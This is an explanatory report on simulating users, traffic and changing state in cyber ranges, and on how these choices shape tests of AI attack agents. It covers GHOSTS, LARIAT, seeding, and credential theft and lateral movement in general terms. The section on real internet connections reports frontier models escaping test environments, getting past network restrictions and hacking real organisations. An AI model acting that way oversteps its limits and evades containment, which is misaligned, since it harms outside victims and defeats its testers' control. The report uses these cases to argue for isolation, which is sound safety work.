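# Simulated users and background activity in cyber ranges, and their effect on tests of AI attackers

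## What does activity in a cyber range consist of?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people try out attacks and defences. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the American standards institute NIST, describes a simulated version of an organisation's local network, including its systems, tools and applications, along with a simulated internet. Trainees use ranges to practise safely and legally, developers use them to try out products, and organisations use them to test their own security.

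Most ranges have no connection to the outside world, so that a test cannot damage live networks. Operators therefore have to generate all network activity from scratch, as Braje (2016) explains in *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges*, drawing on work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. This includes logins and incoming mail, which occur in a real office without any planning by the security team.

A quiet range has running machines but no simulated users, and little traffic beyond what the machines send by themselves. A populated range has simulated users, background traffic, stored content and a state that changes during the test. A simulated user is a program that does what an employee would do on a range machine. Some of the literature calls it a non-player character (NPC), a term from video games. Background traffic is network communication that is part of neither the attack nor the defence. Many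 ranges fall between quiet and populated; for example, a range may have full mailboxes but no simulated users to read them.

### The intruder and the agent

Three stages of an intrusion matter here. Reconnaissance means finding out which machines, services, accounts and data a network holds. When the attacker is already inside, the American non-profit MITRE lists this as "Discovery" in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Credential theft means obtaining something that lets the attacker act as someone else: a password, a password hash, or a ticket or token. A hash is the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, and an attacker can sometimes use it as it is. A ticket or token proves for a limited time that a user has already logged in. Lateral movement means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Attackers may bring their own remote-access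 tools for this, but MITRE notes that they may also use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the system, which can be stealthier.

In most corporate networks, these stages involve Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, machines and permissions. A single account may give access to dozens of machines. An intruder uses reconnaissance to find out which account is worth stealing, logs in to the next machine with the stolen credential, and may find further credentials there.

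An AI agent on a range runs in a loop. A language model is given a goal and the results so far and writes a command, then software runs the command and returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent had the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack software, and some additional ones. It had to take sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated corporate network, in 32 steps that included reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement.

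The agent also had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Reading counts against that budget, so a list of four hundred accounts or a folder of old mail uses up tokens even if it holds nothing useful. When the record of a long run nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary written by the model. That summary may leave out a server name that looked unimportant in the first hour. Background activity therefore hinders an AI agent even if no defender is present.

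Ranges differ from capture-the-flag tasks, the older kind of test, in which the agent has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes those tasks as having at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, so that a quick scan reveals nearly everything. It describes attacking a corporate network as open-ended exploration in which a chain of vulnerabilities may lead nowhere.

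AISI's ranges test assumed breach, meaning that the attacker starts inside the network. Ghanem said in February 2025 that his team did not evaluate whether an agent could exploit users once it was in. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* still described small, undefended enterprise networks to which the attacker already had initial access. Starting inside removes the most familiar way employees help attackers, which is letting them in by clicking a link in a fraudulent email. The remaining activity is what employees do and leave behind inside the network.

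### Four layers of activity

**What machines send by themselves.** A computer sends network traffic even when nobody is using it, so a range without simulated users still has some background activity. The computer broadcasts requests to learn which neighbour holds a given address, looks up names, corrects its clock and checks for updates. Microsoft's *Manage connection endpoints for Windows 11 Enterprise* lists connections logged from a Windows 11 virtual machine that was left idle for a week. The list has two dozen headings, including security certificates, diagnostic reports, a test of whether the internet is reachable, the weather app and Xbox Live. It omits traffic to an organisation's own servers, which would interest an intruder most, because the test machine did not belong to a Windows domain (a network under Active Directory) and Microsoft reported only connections to public addresses.

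Users log in, read and send mail, browse the web and open files on shared drives. Each of these actions triggers others. For example, visiting a website causes a name lookup, and opening a shared file causes a permissions check. Braje gives these second- and third-order effects as one reason to have simulated users operate real applications.

The layer left by past use consists of mailboxes, documents, browser histories, saved passwords and the accounts of people who left years ago. A builder can put all of it in place beforehand, so no one has to be active during the test. Lincoln Laboratory's build software could create users in bulk, with Active Directory credentials and mailboxes, but new mailboxes are empty, so the builder also has to fill them. All of this material has to be consistent with the rest of the network. Ghanem gives the example of a PDF in one part of a network that leaks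 information about the architecture of another part, and he says this kind of consistency is very hard to get from tools that assemble ranges automatically.

**Changing state** means alterations during a test that the attacker did not cause, such as logins, reboots, new files and changed passwords. This layer overlaps with user activity, since a login is both a user action and a change of state. The report treats it separately because it can make the attacker's knowledge outdated. A map of the network made at nine o'clock may be wrong by noon. Some changes, such as a scheduled restart, need no user. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) states that in conventional ranges the vulnerable machines sit idle and the environment changes only in response to the participant. The paper comes from a company that makes attack agents and a company that sells ranges,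 and it argues for a more active product, but its description of a quiet range is accurate.

### One workstation from nine to ten

In a hypothetical example, an intruder has already gained administrator rights on a Windows computer in an accounts department. The computer belongs to an Active Directory domain.

In the quiet range, the machine does very little between nine and ten. It looks up the name of the domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory, and checks its clock. It may fetch the latest policy settings. It tries to reach Microsoft's update servers but gets no answer unless the builders have simulated an internet. By ten, its condition hasn't changed, apart from anything the intruder has done to it.

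In the populated range, a clerk logs in at 9:02. The domain controller checks the password and issues tickets. This starts a session, the period in which a user is logged in to a machine and the machine may hold traces of the user's credentials. The mail program connects to its server. At 9:15 the clerk saves a spreadsheet to the finance department's shared drive, then looks something up on a supplier's website. The printer fails at 9:40, and a help desk technician logs in to the clerk's computer with an administrator's account to fix the problem. At 9:55 the computer installs an update and restarts.

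| Where the intruder looks | Quiet range | Populated range |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to and from the machine | Address requests, name lookups, clock and update checks | The same, plus connections that show which mail and file servers the department uses |
| Memory | The machine's own credentials | Traces of the clerk's credentials, and from 9:40 the technician's |
| Disk | System files, hashes of local accounts, anything the designer planted | Documents, mail, browser history, perhaps a password in a spreadsheet |
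| The directory | Accounts with no record of a login | Accounts in daily use, among others that lie dormant |
| The same machine at ten | No change | Memory cleared by the restart; the intruder's program gone if it ran only there |

In the right-hand column, the intruder has more to read and take, and the result depends on timing. A search of memory at 9:20 may find the clerk's credentials. At 9:45 the same search may also find the technician's, which probably open many other computers. Just after the restart, it finds neither. An agent that searches once, at 9:05, and moves on will never learn that the technician was there. In the quiet range, the time of the search makes no difference, and the intruder can go through everything in minutes. Any credential there that leads further was planted by a designer for the intruder to find.

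### Why ranges had users before they had AI agents

Simulated users imitate employees doing their jobs, while simulated defenders look for intruders and try to stop them. The two are easy to confuse because both are programs that act on the range during an attack. The agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add to their ranges are defenders. They are language models that tighten the settings of machines, watch for break-ins and respond to them. The researchers placed one at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, or a single one with full control over all the machines. They call a range with such agents "dynamic" even if it has no simulated employees. A range can also have simulated employees but no defenders, in which case the employees keep working while an intruder copies files.

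The two kinds of program are connected, and the connection explains why people began simulating users, which they did for defenders. Nikolov (2020), in *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework*, wanted simulated users for testing detection algorithms and for student exercises, because without background noise the attack is the only real activity on the network and detecting it becomes trivial. Braje makes the same point about network intrusion-detection tools, which commonly mistake normal traffic for malicious traffic. A clean network has no normal traffic for them to misjudge, so testing a tool there makes it look better than it is. Trainees also need background activity, because they are learning to pick out an intruder from a day's worth of ordinary office work.

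Tests of AI attackers measure the attack, and many have no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that its ranges had none and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The traditional reason for simulating users doesn't apply when there is no detector to fool, but their absence still matters because users also affect the attacker directly.

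### Two opposed effects

Users make an intruder's work harder. An agent has to use part of its budget sorting through their accounts, files and connections, most of which are useless to it. Users change passwords and restart machines, which can remove a foothold that took an attacker hours to gain. They may also notice signs of an attack. An employee whose account is suddenly locked will call the help desk, but a simulated employee will do so only if someone has programmed it to.

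Users also help the attacker. Their sessions expose credentials, their documents describe how the organisation works, and their habits show which servers matter and when an administrator tends to log in. Their traffic makes the attacker's activity harder to spot. Braje adds that simulated users who operate real applications can click on malicious links and download infected files, which gives the attacker more machines from which to continue the attack.

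A single event can make an attack both harder and easier. When a simulated clerk logs in, the attacker has one more account to sort through but also one more set of credentials to steal. Which effect is larger may also depend on the agent. An agent with a larger budget can read through more clutter, but it still can't find credentials that don't exist. Designers of quiet ranges therefore plant credentials by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than real ones, depending on where the designer puts them.

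A test on a quiet range could therefore overstate what an agent could do to a company, if the range is easier than a real network, or understate it, if the range is harder. Understating the danger is more worrying for anyone who uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release. The direct way to find out which error occurs is a paired comparison, in which the same agent runs on two versions of a range that differ in only one respect, such as whether they include user sessions. Even this comparison is limited by the simulation's fidelity, which is how closely simulated activity matches the activity of real users on a stated measure. For example, a simulated clerk that logs in at exactly 9:02 every day and never mistypes a password may be a poor substitute for a real one.

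## How are traffic, logins and daily routines scripted?

The easiest way to put traffic on a quiet range is to record the packets crossing a working network and replay them on the range. Javali and Revadigar's *Network Web Traffic Generator for Cyber Range Exercises* describes one tool for this, Tcpreplay, which can change the addresses so that the packets seem to come from the range's own machines. Its main purpose is stress-testing firewalls and similar devices, which only have to inspect packets and pass them on.

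A live machine can't take part in a recorded conversation. Most web, mail and file traffic runs over TCP, a protocol in which both computers choose a random starting number for each new connection and acknowledge the other's. Replayed packets acknowledge the original server's number, so a live server discards them. Replaying traffic also doesn't log anyone in or start any programs, so the supposed sender's event logs and memory don't change. An intruder listening on the network sees a clerk's computer talking to a mail server, but finds no mail program or session after breaking into that computer. The recording may also contain account names from the original network, and an AI agent could spend part of its budget trying accounts that don't exist on the range.

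Flowreplay, a related tool, opens a real connection and sends the client's half of a recording to a real server. The server answers and may write a log entry, but the client's next message is already fixed. If the server sends a new login challenge, the recorded answer to the old one is wrong and the exchange fails.

Replayed traffic also repeats, which Javali and Revadigar give as a reason to avoid it in exercises. Defer (2023), in *Generating realistic background traffic Using GHOSTS framework*, explains that trainees learn the pattern, ignore it, and spot the suspicious packets. Repetition matters less for an AI agent that starts each run with no memory of the last, although the agent could still notice a short loop within a run.

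### Generating traffic from statistics

A statistical generator produces new traffic that shares some measured properties with real traffic, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Braje mentions BreakingPoint, a commercial product that imitates many network protocols at high volume. Lincoln Laboratory used it to add bulk and variety to its background traffic. Products like this suit tests where the amount of traffic matters more than its meaning, such as measuring how much a link can carry.

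Javali and Revadigar model which web pages a person visits. They took a million browsing sessions from a news site whose pages fall into 17 categories, such as weather, business and sports. Each session is a list of category numbers. If one category makes up at least a set share of a session (40% in their example), they class the session as goal-oriented, meaning the user was looking for something in particular, and otherwise as general browsing.

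For each type of session, they then build a first-order Markov model, in which the next page depends only on the current one. The model is a table of probabilities, obtained by counting visitors' moves between pages. In their worked example, visitors left a page in category 13 three times, once each for another page in category 13, a page in category 6 and a page in category 7, so each move gets a probability of one third. To generate a session, the program starts on a page, draws the next one according to the table, and repeats.

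A second version needs no recorded sessions. The administrator picks a favourite category and its weight, and the program divides the remaining probability equally among the others. Alternatively, the program draws all the weights at random by stick-breaking, which gives the first category a random fraction of the total probability, the second a random fraction of what is left, and so on. If the first two fractions are 0.5 and 0.4, the first category gets 0.5, the second gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 goes to the other categories. A single setting controls whether a few categories dominate or the weights spread out, so one administrator can create many simulated users with different interests.

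A generator of this kind can send real requests, which name servers and web servers log. But it sends them from a Python program instead of a browser, so it leaves no browsing history or saved passwords on the sending machine, and it can run when nobody has logged in. The simulated user also keeps no information from earlier pages, so it can't look up a supplier and then put the supplier's address in a letter.

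### Operating real applications

LARIAT, a Lincoln Laboratory system dating from the early 2000s, simulates users by operating real applications. Braje describes a later redesign. If an application has an interface that lets other programs control it, LARIAT uses that interface. Otherwise, a tool called K0ALA analyses the machine's video output to recognise buttons and text fields by their appearance, then sends mouse movements and keystrokes. To open a website, it finds the address bar, clicks on it and types the address.

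K0ALA can do this from outside the machine, through a remote screen connection or the hardware that lets one keyboard control several computers, so the workstation only has to run the applications an employee would use. This helps in tests of AI attackers, because an agent that lists the running programs won't find one that reveals the simulation.

A separate modelling language combines single actions into routines. In one routine, a simulated user might search the web for facts on a topic and put them into a Word document. A builder can combine such routines differently for an analyst and an intelligence officer. The language also handles failures, so a simulated user can send a message by webmail if the mail server is down.

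Each simulated user needs a complete operating system with its applications, so the same computers produce far less traffic than they would with a packet generator. But the range then has real sessions, documents and logs for an intruder to find. Lincoln Laboratory licensed the technology to SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges.

### GHOSTS

GHOSTS, an open-source system from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is built on the same principle. Updyke, Dobson and colleagues developed it for military training exercises and described it in *GHOSTS in the Machine* (2018). They wanted participants to see no appreciable difference between human and software activity, so they had GHOSTS control the browser installed on the machine, even though a program can request a web page much more easily without one.

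The Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes a system with two main parts. A client on each simulated user's machine carries out the activities, and a central server tracks the clients, collects their results and can send them new tasks. The client reads its tasks from a timeline, a file that lists each task's type, start time and duration. Each entry calls a handler, the part of the client that operates one kind of application, such as a browser, a spreadsheet program or a command line.

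The server can also assign a timeline to a whole machine group. This saves work but can produce implausible behaviour. If forty computers in an accounts department share a timeline with fixed times, forty simulated clerks will open Excel at exactly 9:15. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *What's New in GHOSTS v8*, version 8 lets the builder set random delays before or after an activity. These delays would make the clerks open Excel at different times.

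Version 8 also incorporated two previously separate modules. One of them, Animator, generates identities with many personal details, which the Software Engineering Institute draws from existing datasets so that they are realistically distributed. Carnegie Mellon University's description of the software lists other components, including a lighter Windows client for weak hardware and a social media server where simulated users can post.

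Updyke and colleagues report that in one exercise of about two weeks, GHOSTS tracked 100 simulated users, who carried out 1,652,958 operations in 34,579 hours of managed time. Each user averaged one operation every 75 seconds. Activity was higher at first, but the researchers reduced it after hearing from observers and participants.

In the same exercise, the clients contacted the server 3.7 million times to ask for instructions or deliver results, more than twice for every operation. Updyke and colleagues wanted to hide this control traffic from the participants. On a range where this traffic shares the office network, an intruder would see every workstation regularly calling a server that has no business purpose. Version 8 has begun to replace these calls with a permanent connection, which anyone can still see by listing a machine's open connections.

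### A clerk's morning as a timeline

Suppose a builder wants a clerk to browse the web, edit a spreadsheet and send an email. The timeline has three entries. The first runs Firefox in a loop from 9:00 to 17:00, visiting a random site from a list of twelve and then waiting two to ten minutes before the next visit. The second starts Excel at 9:15 and saves a workbook to the finance department's shared drive. The third emails the workbook to the clerk's manager at 9:40.

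The scripted activity can't start until the simulated clerk is logged in. In *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, Bennouna (2025) set Windows to log in automatically when the machine starts. If the account belongs to the domain, this starts the same kind of session as a clerk logging in by hand.

At 9:00 the client starts Firefox through Geckodriver, a program that turns instructions such as "open this website" into browser commands. Firefox looks up the site's address on the range's name server, connects to the web server, and fetches the page with its images and scripts. Both servers can log the visit. But Geckodriver gives Firefox a temporary profile by default, so unless the builder chooses a permanent one, an intruder may find no browsing history or saved web passwords on the workstation after a full day of browsing.

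To save an Excel workbook on the file server, the simulated clerk's computer gets a ticket for that server from the domain controller and presents it. The file server can then log a network login under the clerk's name, and the new file has the clerk as its owner. On the workstation, Excel adds the file to its list of recent documents, where an intruder can see which server holds the finance department's files.

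At 9:40 the mail program sends the message to the mail server, which delivers it to the manager's mailbox. A copy stays in the clerk's sent folder. If the manager's machine also runs a client, that client can reply. The builder decides what the message and workbook contain. Random filler creates realistic connections and logins, but an intruder can't learn anything about the company from it. Language models can write more plausible content.

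GHOSTS also has a handler for Remote Desktop, the Windows program for using one computer from another. A timeline can therefore have a simulated technician log in to the clerk's workstation, like the help desk visit in the earlier example, which would expose more powerful credentials than the clerk's. A range where every user only browses and writes documents would have plenty of traffic but would not give an attacker the chance to steal a technician's credentials.

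### When the installation helps the intruder

Software that runs simulated users needs access that an office would never grant, and this can make the range easier to attack. Bennouna's automatic login stores the user's password as readable text in the Windows registry, the database of system settings. An intruder who looks there gets a working password that is stored only because of the simulation.

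Bennouna also found that someone had to start the client by hand on each machine, which is impractical with hundreds of users. Basile Ameeuw's 2022 scripts start all the clients from one server. To make them work, Bennouna turned off the antivirus program's real-time scanning, shared each machine's whole C drive and turned off password protection for shared folders. A registry change also let local administrators keep their full rights when they connected over the network. These settings were adequate for demonstrating log monitoring, but on a range for AI attackers they would remove several of the obstacles that a test of lateral movement is supposed to include.

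A builder can avoid most of this by installing the client in the virtual machine template and setting it to start at login. The program and its timeline would still be on the disk, and an agent that found them could read the clerk's entire schedule and conclude that it was on a range.

### Droids and ACTING

Two systems from 2026 build on the same idea of timed tasks. The first, Droids, is part of a test environment that Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues built at the defence company Thales and describe in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026). Droids has three classes of job. Primitive jobs carry out single actions, such as requesting a page. Stochastic jobs add randomness, and composite jobs determine which jobs run one after another and which run at the same time. For example, a composite job might run a clerk's browsing and file access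 at the same time. Within the file access, a stochastic job would randomly select whether to read or write a file and how long to wait, and a primitive job would send the request to the file server.

The network in the case study had five legitimate users and two machines that the attacker already controlled. It ran in containers, which are lighter than full virtual machines. The users crawled websites and accessed a file server, so the network carried realistic types of request. But containers of this kind share a Linux kernel, so an intruder who broke into one would not find the Windows sessions and domain credentials of an ordinary office computer.

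Hürten and colleagues used the traffic to train and test an intrusion detector. They did not compare their simulated users with real ones, and left comparison with real-world data to future work. In the main dataset, they chose delays between actions that made 9.2% of all connections malicious, because a detector learns better from a balanced mixture. With more realistic delays, the share fell to 1.5%.

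ACTING is a European defence project that links separate cyber ranges for joint exercises. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's user simulator, which has three types of user. Grey users do neutral things such as browsing and creating files. Red users attack, for instance by sending fraudulent mail. Blue users behave harmlessly and respond to such mail and to network events according to a profile, such as basic or advanced IT user.

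Because the simulated users respond to fraudulent mail, an attacker can influence them. This could matter even in an assumed-breach test, because an intruder who controls the clerk's mailbox can write to the manager as the clerk. If users only follow a timetable, nobody reads that message, and the agent gains nothing from a method that might work in a company. Christou and colleagues give no click rates for the two profiles and report no measurements of the simulator. A builder who copied the idea would have to choose the rates, and that choice would determine how often the attack succeeds.

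### Scheduling changes to the network

The same tools can change the state of the network during a test. Before an ACTING exercise, the organisers set the number of users, their roles, and a time for each action. Trainers can still alter the users' timelines or behaviour during the exercise. In GHOSTS, organisers can send a single machine a new configuration with commands to run. LARIAT had a basic scripting language for scheduling an action at a set time or within a certain interval of another action.

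A client that runs inside the user's session can't perform the login itself, because it can't start until the session exists. Automatic login solves this for the first login of the day, but if the user logs out at lunch and returns at one, something outside the session has to enter the password. A tool like K0ALA can do this by typing at the login screen as a person would.

A builder can script a restart with just a command in the timeline or an instruction to the software that runs the virtual machines, but also has to make sure that the client starts again afterwards. Otherwise every restart removes a simulated user, and the range may be nearly quiet by evening.

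Changing a password takes more coordination. A script on the domain controller can set a new one at noon, but the simulated user's automatic login has to be updated too, or the user can't log in after the next restart. A stolen password stops working at noon, while a stolen ticket usually remains valid until it expires, by default after ten hours. The range therefore has to change the password in the real directory to test whether an agent understands this difference.

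To add a machine, the builder's software copies a template, names the copy and joins it to the domain. With GHOSTS, the server can then add the machine to a group so that it receives the group's timeline.

Events scheduled by clock time favour faster AI agents. For example, if a computer restarts at 9:55, only an agent that is fast enough can search the computer's memory first. This is fair if speed is part of what the test should measure. But an agent can also be slow because the computers serving its language model are busy, and then the schedule makes the attack harder for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill. The builder could instead schedule the restart after a certain number of the agent's commands, though this would make the timetable less natural.

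### Random seeds and repeatable runs

Varied behaviour makes a range more realistic but makes runs harder to compare. If a simulated technician visits at 9:40 in one run and 15:00 in the next, the second agent may do worse only because it had less time to find the credentials exposed by the visit.

Random seeds reduce this problem. A computer program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long, irregular-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the first three delays with seed 7 are four, nine and two minutes, they will be the same every time the program starts with that seed. Seed 8 gives a different sequence of delays that is just as repeatable.

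Each simulated user should have a separate seed, because if they all draw from one sequence of random numbers, adding a user or an action changes the numbers the others receive. A builder can also draw all the random times beforehand and write them into the timelines as fixed times, which works with any tool that follows a timetable, even one without a seed setting. Hürten and colleagues describe the behaviour of Droids as "reproducible yet stochastic" and keep its settings, such as how active a user is and how much the timing varies, in profiles that others can reuse.

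Reusing a seed repeats the plan, but the events can still differ. Programs start faster or slower depending on how busy the hardware is, and two requests sent at almost the same moment may arrive in either order. Windows also creates new session keys each time. The language model behind the agent usually chooses its words partly at random, so the agent may issue different commands even if the range behaves identically. Those commands can change what the users do. If the agent locks the clerk's account, the clerk's mail and file traffic stops for the rest of the morning, and a user who reacts to failures, as LARIAT's do, will start doing other things. Researchers therefore need several runs with the same seed to see how much the agent varies, and several seeds to see how much the results depend on the particular morning.

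### Where simulated browsing goes

Simulated users on an isolated range need websites to browse. Lincoln Laboratory copied the top-level pages of tens of thousands of websites and a smaller number of sites in depth, then served the copies from its own web servers. It collected new copies periodically because the old ones didn't update. It also reproduced the root of the internet's naming system, so that looking up a site's usual address led to the copy.

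Services such as Gmail can't be copied because Google doesn't release the software, so Lincoln Laboratory used Zimbra, an open-source mail program, under the real service's name. The traffic isn't identical, but Braje argues that for most purposes, how users interact with the service is what matters.

GHOSTS instead uses Pandora, a server that infers what a visitor probably wanted, generates suitable content and returns it. It can also serve fixed content that the builder has prepared. Generating content saves the builder from copying the web. However, attackers often look for hidden pages by guessing their addresses, and a server that makes up whatever a visitor requests would appear to have every page they guess. An AI agent could waste many tokens on such a server, although it might also realise that the site is artificial.

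A gap in the simulated internet can badly distort the traffic. In one dataset from Hürten and colleagues, the simulated users' browsers tried to send usage data to an outside service whose address the range's name server could not resolve. The failed lookups made up about 216,000 of 238,000 recorded connections. On this dataset, the F1 score of the researchers' intrusion detector, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. An intruder listening on that network would also have had to find the useful traffic among these pointless queries.

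### The risk of a real connection

Some set-ups connect the range to the real internet, which removes the need for copied sites. Bennouna's virtual machines had internet access so that their users could visit real websites. Before staging an attack, Bennouna gave each machine a second, isolated connection to keep malicious traffic off the research network, but the instructions don't include removing the first. That may be acceptable when a person controls the attack and knows which connection to use, but an AI agent on such a machine could reach real systems.

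*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from tests over the summer and hacked real organisations and websites. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A convincing simulated internet makes this kind of mistake harder for an agent to notice, because a real company's server and a copied one may look alike.

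Three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list of destinations where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

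Simulated users make that advice harder to follow. A tester might block the agent's own machine from the internet but allow the clerk's browser to visit a few real news sites. Once the agent takes over the clerk's workstation, which is part of its task, it also has the clerk's access. The approved destinations therefore have to be safe for every machine the agent could reach, and the gateway becomes a possible target. The control server for the simulated users needs the same care, since it can run commands on all of their machines.

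Several experts told Alspach (2026), for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that tests of the most capable models may need a completely separate environment, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions. Instructions to the agent can't replace isolation, and the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Copying websites for a range's simulated users takes more work than connecting the range to the real ones, but an agent that attacks a copied site damages only the copy.

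## Can learned models produce more convincing users, mail and documents?

A simulated clerk that follows a timeline opens Excel at 9:15 even if the file server has crashed. The save fails, and at 9:40 the script tries to email a workbook that doesn't exist. A real clerk would try again, save the file somewhere else or call the help desk, and a technician might then log in to the clerk's computer with their own credentials. Builders can script such reactions, like LARIAT's switch to webmail, but they have to anticipate each failure. Timelines also make it hard to keep several people's work consistent. A simulated manager can answer the clerk's message, but the reply may be unrelated unless someone plans both texts together.

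### Agents with goals

One remedy is to give a simulated user a goal instead of a list of actions. Blythe, Botello and colleagues (2011) did this in *Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans*, using a "belief, desire, intention" model of human reasoning. The agent's beliefs describe its surroundings, its desires are the goals it should reach, and its intentions are the procedures it is carrying out. In each cycle, the agent picks an intention, performs an action or splits the intention into smaller tasks, and then checks its surroundings. If a procedure fails, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal, but it can only choose from a fixed library of methods.

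The agents operated real software on Windows XP desktops. Each agent had a fatigue variable that rose with time and work and made mistakes more likely. When fatigue passed a threshold, the agent took a break, sometimes to browse the web. In the test scenario, a logistics team collected information from websites and entered it in a shared spreadsheet. A manager agent divided up the cells, and workers returned periodically to check the values they had entered. If a value had changed, the worker called an IT agent, who had to log on to the worker's desktop before work could resume.

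Blythe and colleagues then disabled some of the websites. With half of them disabled, the team completed an average of 6 of 10 goals when each cell's information was on only one site, and 9.5 when it was on three. Blythe and colleagues argue that scripted users would do no better than the agents did with one site per cell, but they didn't test a scripted system. The experiment measured how well the team coped with an attack and didn't compare it with a human team.

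For a test of AI attackers, the IT agent may be the most useful part of this design. An intruder that changes a number in the spreadsheet causes a technician to log on. If the technician uses an administrator's account, the intruder can bring valuable credentials to a machine it already controls. If simulated users follow a fixed timeline instead, the technician logs on at a set time, such as 9:40, whatever the intruder does.

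The agents couldn't read, however. When one emailed another about a finished task, the email crossed the test network while a separate network carried the same information in a form the software could process. The recipient waited for the email to arrive before using that information. An intruder could therefore disrupt the team by blocking mail, but a forged email from the manager would have no effect because no matching information would arrive on the second network.

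### Learning from computers and networks

In *D2U* (2021), Oesch, Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory learned their simulated users' behaviour from recordings of real users, rather than designing it as Blythe and colleagues did. They recorded sequences of application use on the users' own computers, such as a mail program followed by a browser and then a spreadsheet. They then trained generative models to produce new sequences that appear to come from the same distribution. The models write these sequences to configuration files, and separate software carries them out on the range's machines. The models don't depend on that software, so a builder could convert their output into timelines for another system.

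Oesch and colleagues initially evaluated the models' fidelity and released their training data with sample configuration files. This approach measures how often an accountant switches between Outlook and Excel, which a builder would otherwise have to guess. It doesn't determine what the accountant writes in either program, and a sequence of actions learned for one person doesn't make a simulated colleague reply.

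Santorsola, Migliau and Caporusso (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Simulating Normal and Malicious Actions*, used trial and error instead. One program learns which connections to make, and another learns what to do once connected, such as logging in, requesting a web page or uploading a file. Both use Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value Q for every action A in every situation S. After each action, the program updates the value:

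Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here R is the reward, S′ is the new situation, α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a request earns a reward of 1 if the firewall allows it and 0 if the firewall blocks it. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0, the value of requesting messages from the mail server rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three allowed attempts, while the value of a blocked request stays at 0, so the program learns to choose requests that the firewall allows.

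The model learns the network's rules. Employees' habits are represented only by settings such as the rate of requests, λ(t), which can vary over the day. The gaps between requests follow the probability density λe^(−λx), so at four requests a minute the average gap is 15 seconds. The builder must also supply the network's layout and firewall rules beforehand. The programs send packets through plug-ins, without operating a browser or word processor, so they add traffic and server logins but leave a workstation's disk looking unused. They can also scan ports and guess passwords, which gives trainees false leads to investigate.

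### Writing mail for a whole office

*Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Airbus CyberSecurity that combines control from outside the machine with generated text. It operates a machine much as K0ALA does. To read the screen, it uses lightweight image matching for buttons that always look the same, a neural network for less predictable elements, and character recognition for menus and links. Random typing delays and curved mouse movements help fool malware that checks for a human at the keyboard, but they matter less for an AI agent that works through a command line and doesn't observe mouse movements.

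Dey and colleagues planned a simulated office by drawing a graph of its employees, projects, working groups and relationships. In this office, friends exchange informal mail, and a developer uses a code editor more often than a manager does. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, to write the messages, using 35,000 publicly available emails labelled with keywords, sentiment and tone. An operator could then request a formal message on a given subject. Only about 20% of the results were usable with minor edits, so someone had to choose among several candidates. The work covered only a single agent and left it to later research to have agents answer each other's mail.

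Current models can easily write a plausible business email, but an office also needs variety. In *SocialForge*, a system for simulating social media in training exercises, Oliveri, Gadek and colleagues found that asking language models directly for content produced little variety because the scenario was too general. An intruder would learn almost nothing about a company from a thousand fluent emails about "the quarterly report". Those emails could also make it easy to pick out the one that a designer wrote by hand to include a server name and a password.

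### Language models as users

A language model can simulate an employee using the same kind of loop that drives an AI attacker. The model receives a persona instead of an attack goal, along with a record of the employee's past actions and the current state of the computer. It then chooses the next action, which may be a command, a tool call such as "open this file", or a click at a point on a screenshot.

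*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated three organisations of 20 employees for a month each: a games company, a financial firm and a medical institution. One persona is a 38-year-old lead programmer who is calm under pressure and likes to work until about 20:00. Each employee consists of several cooperating model instances, including one that plans and another that uses a terminal, a browser and files. The employees write a schedule each morning and change it after talking to colleagues, so a conversation at 10:00 can affect what someone does at 14:00, which happens in a timeline only if the builder wrote both events.

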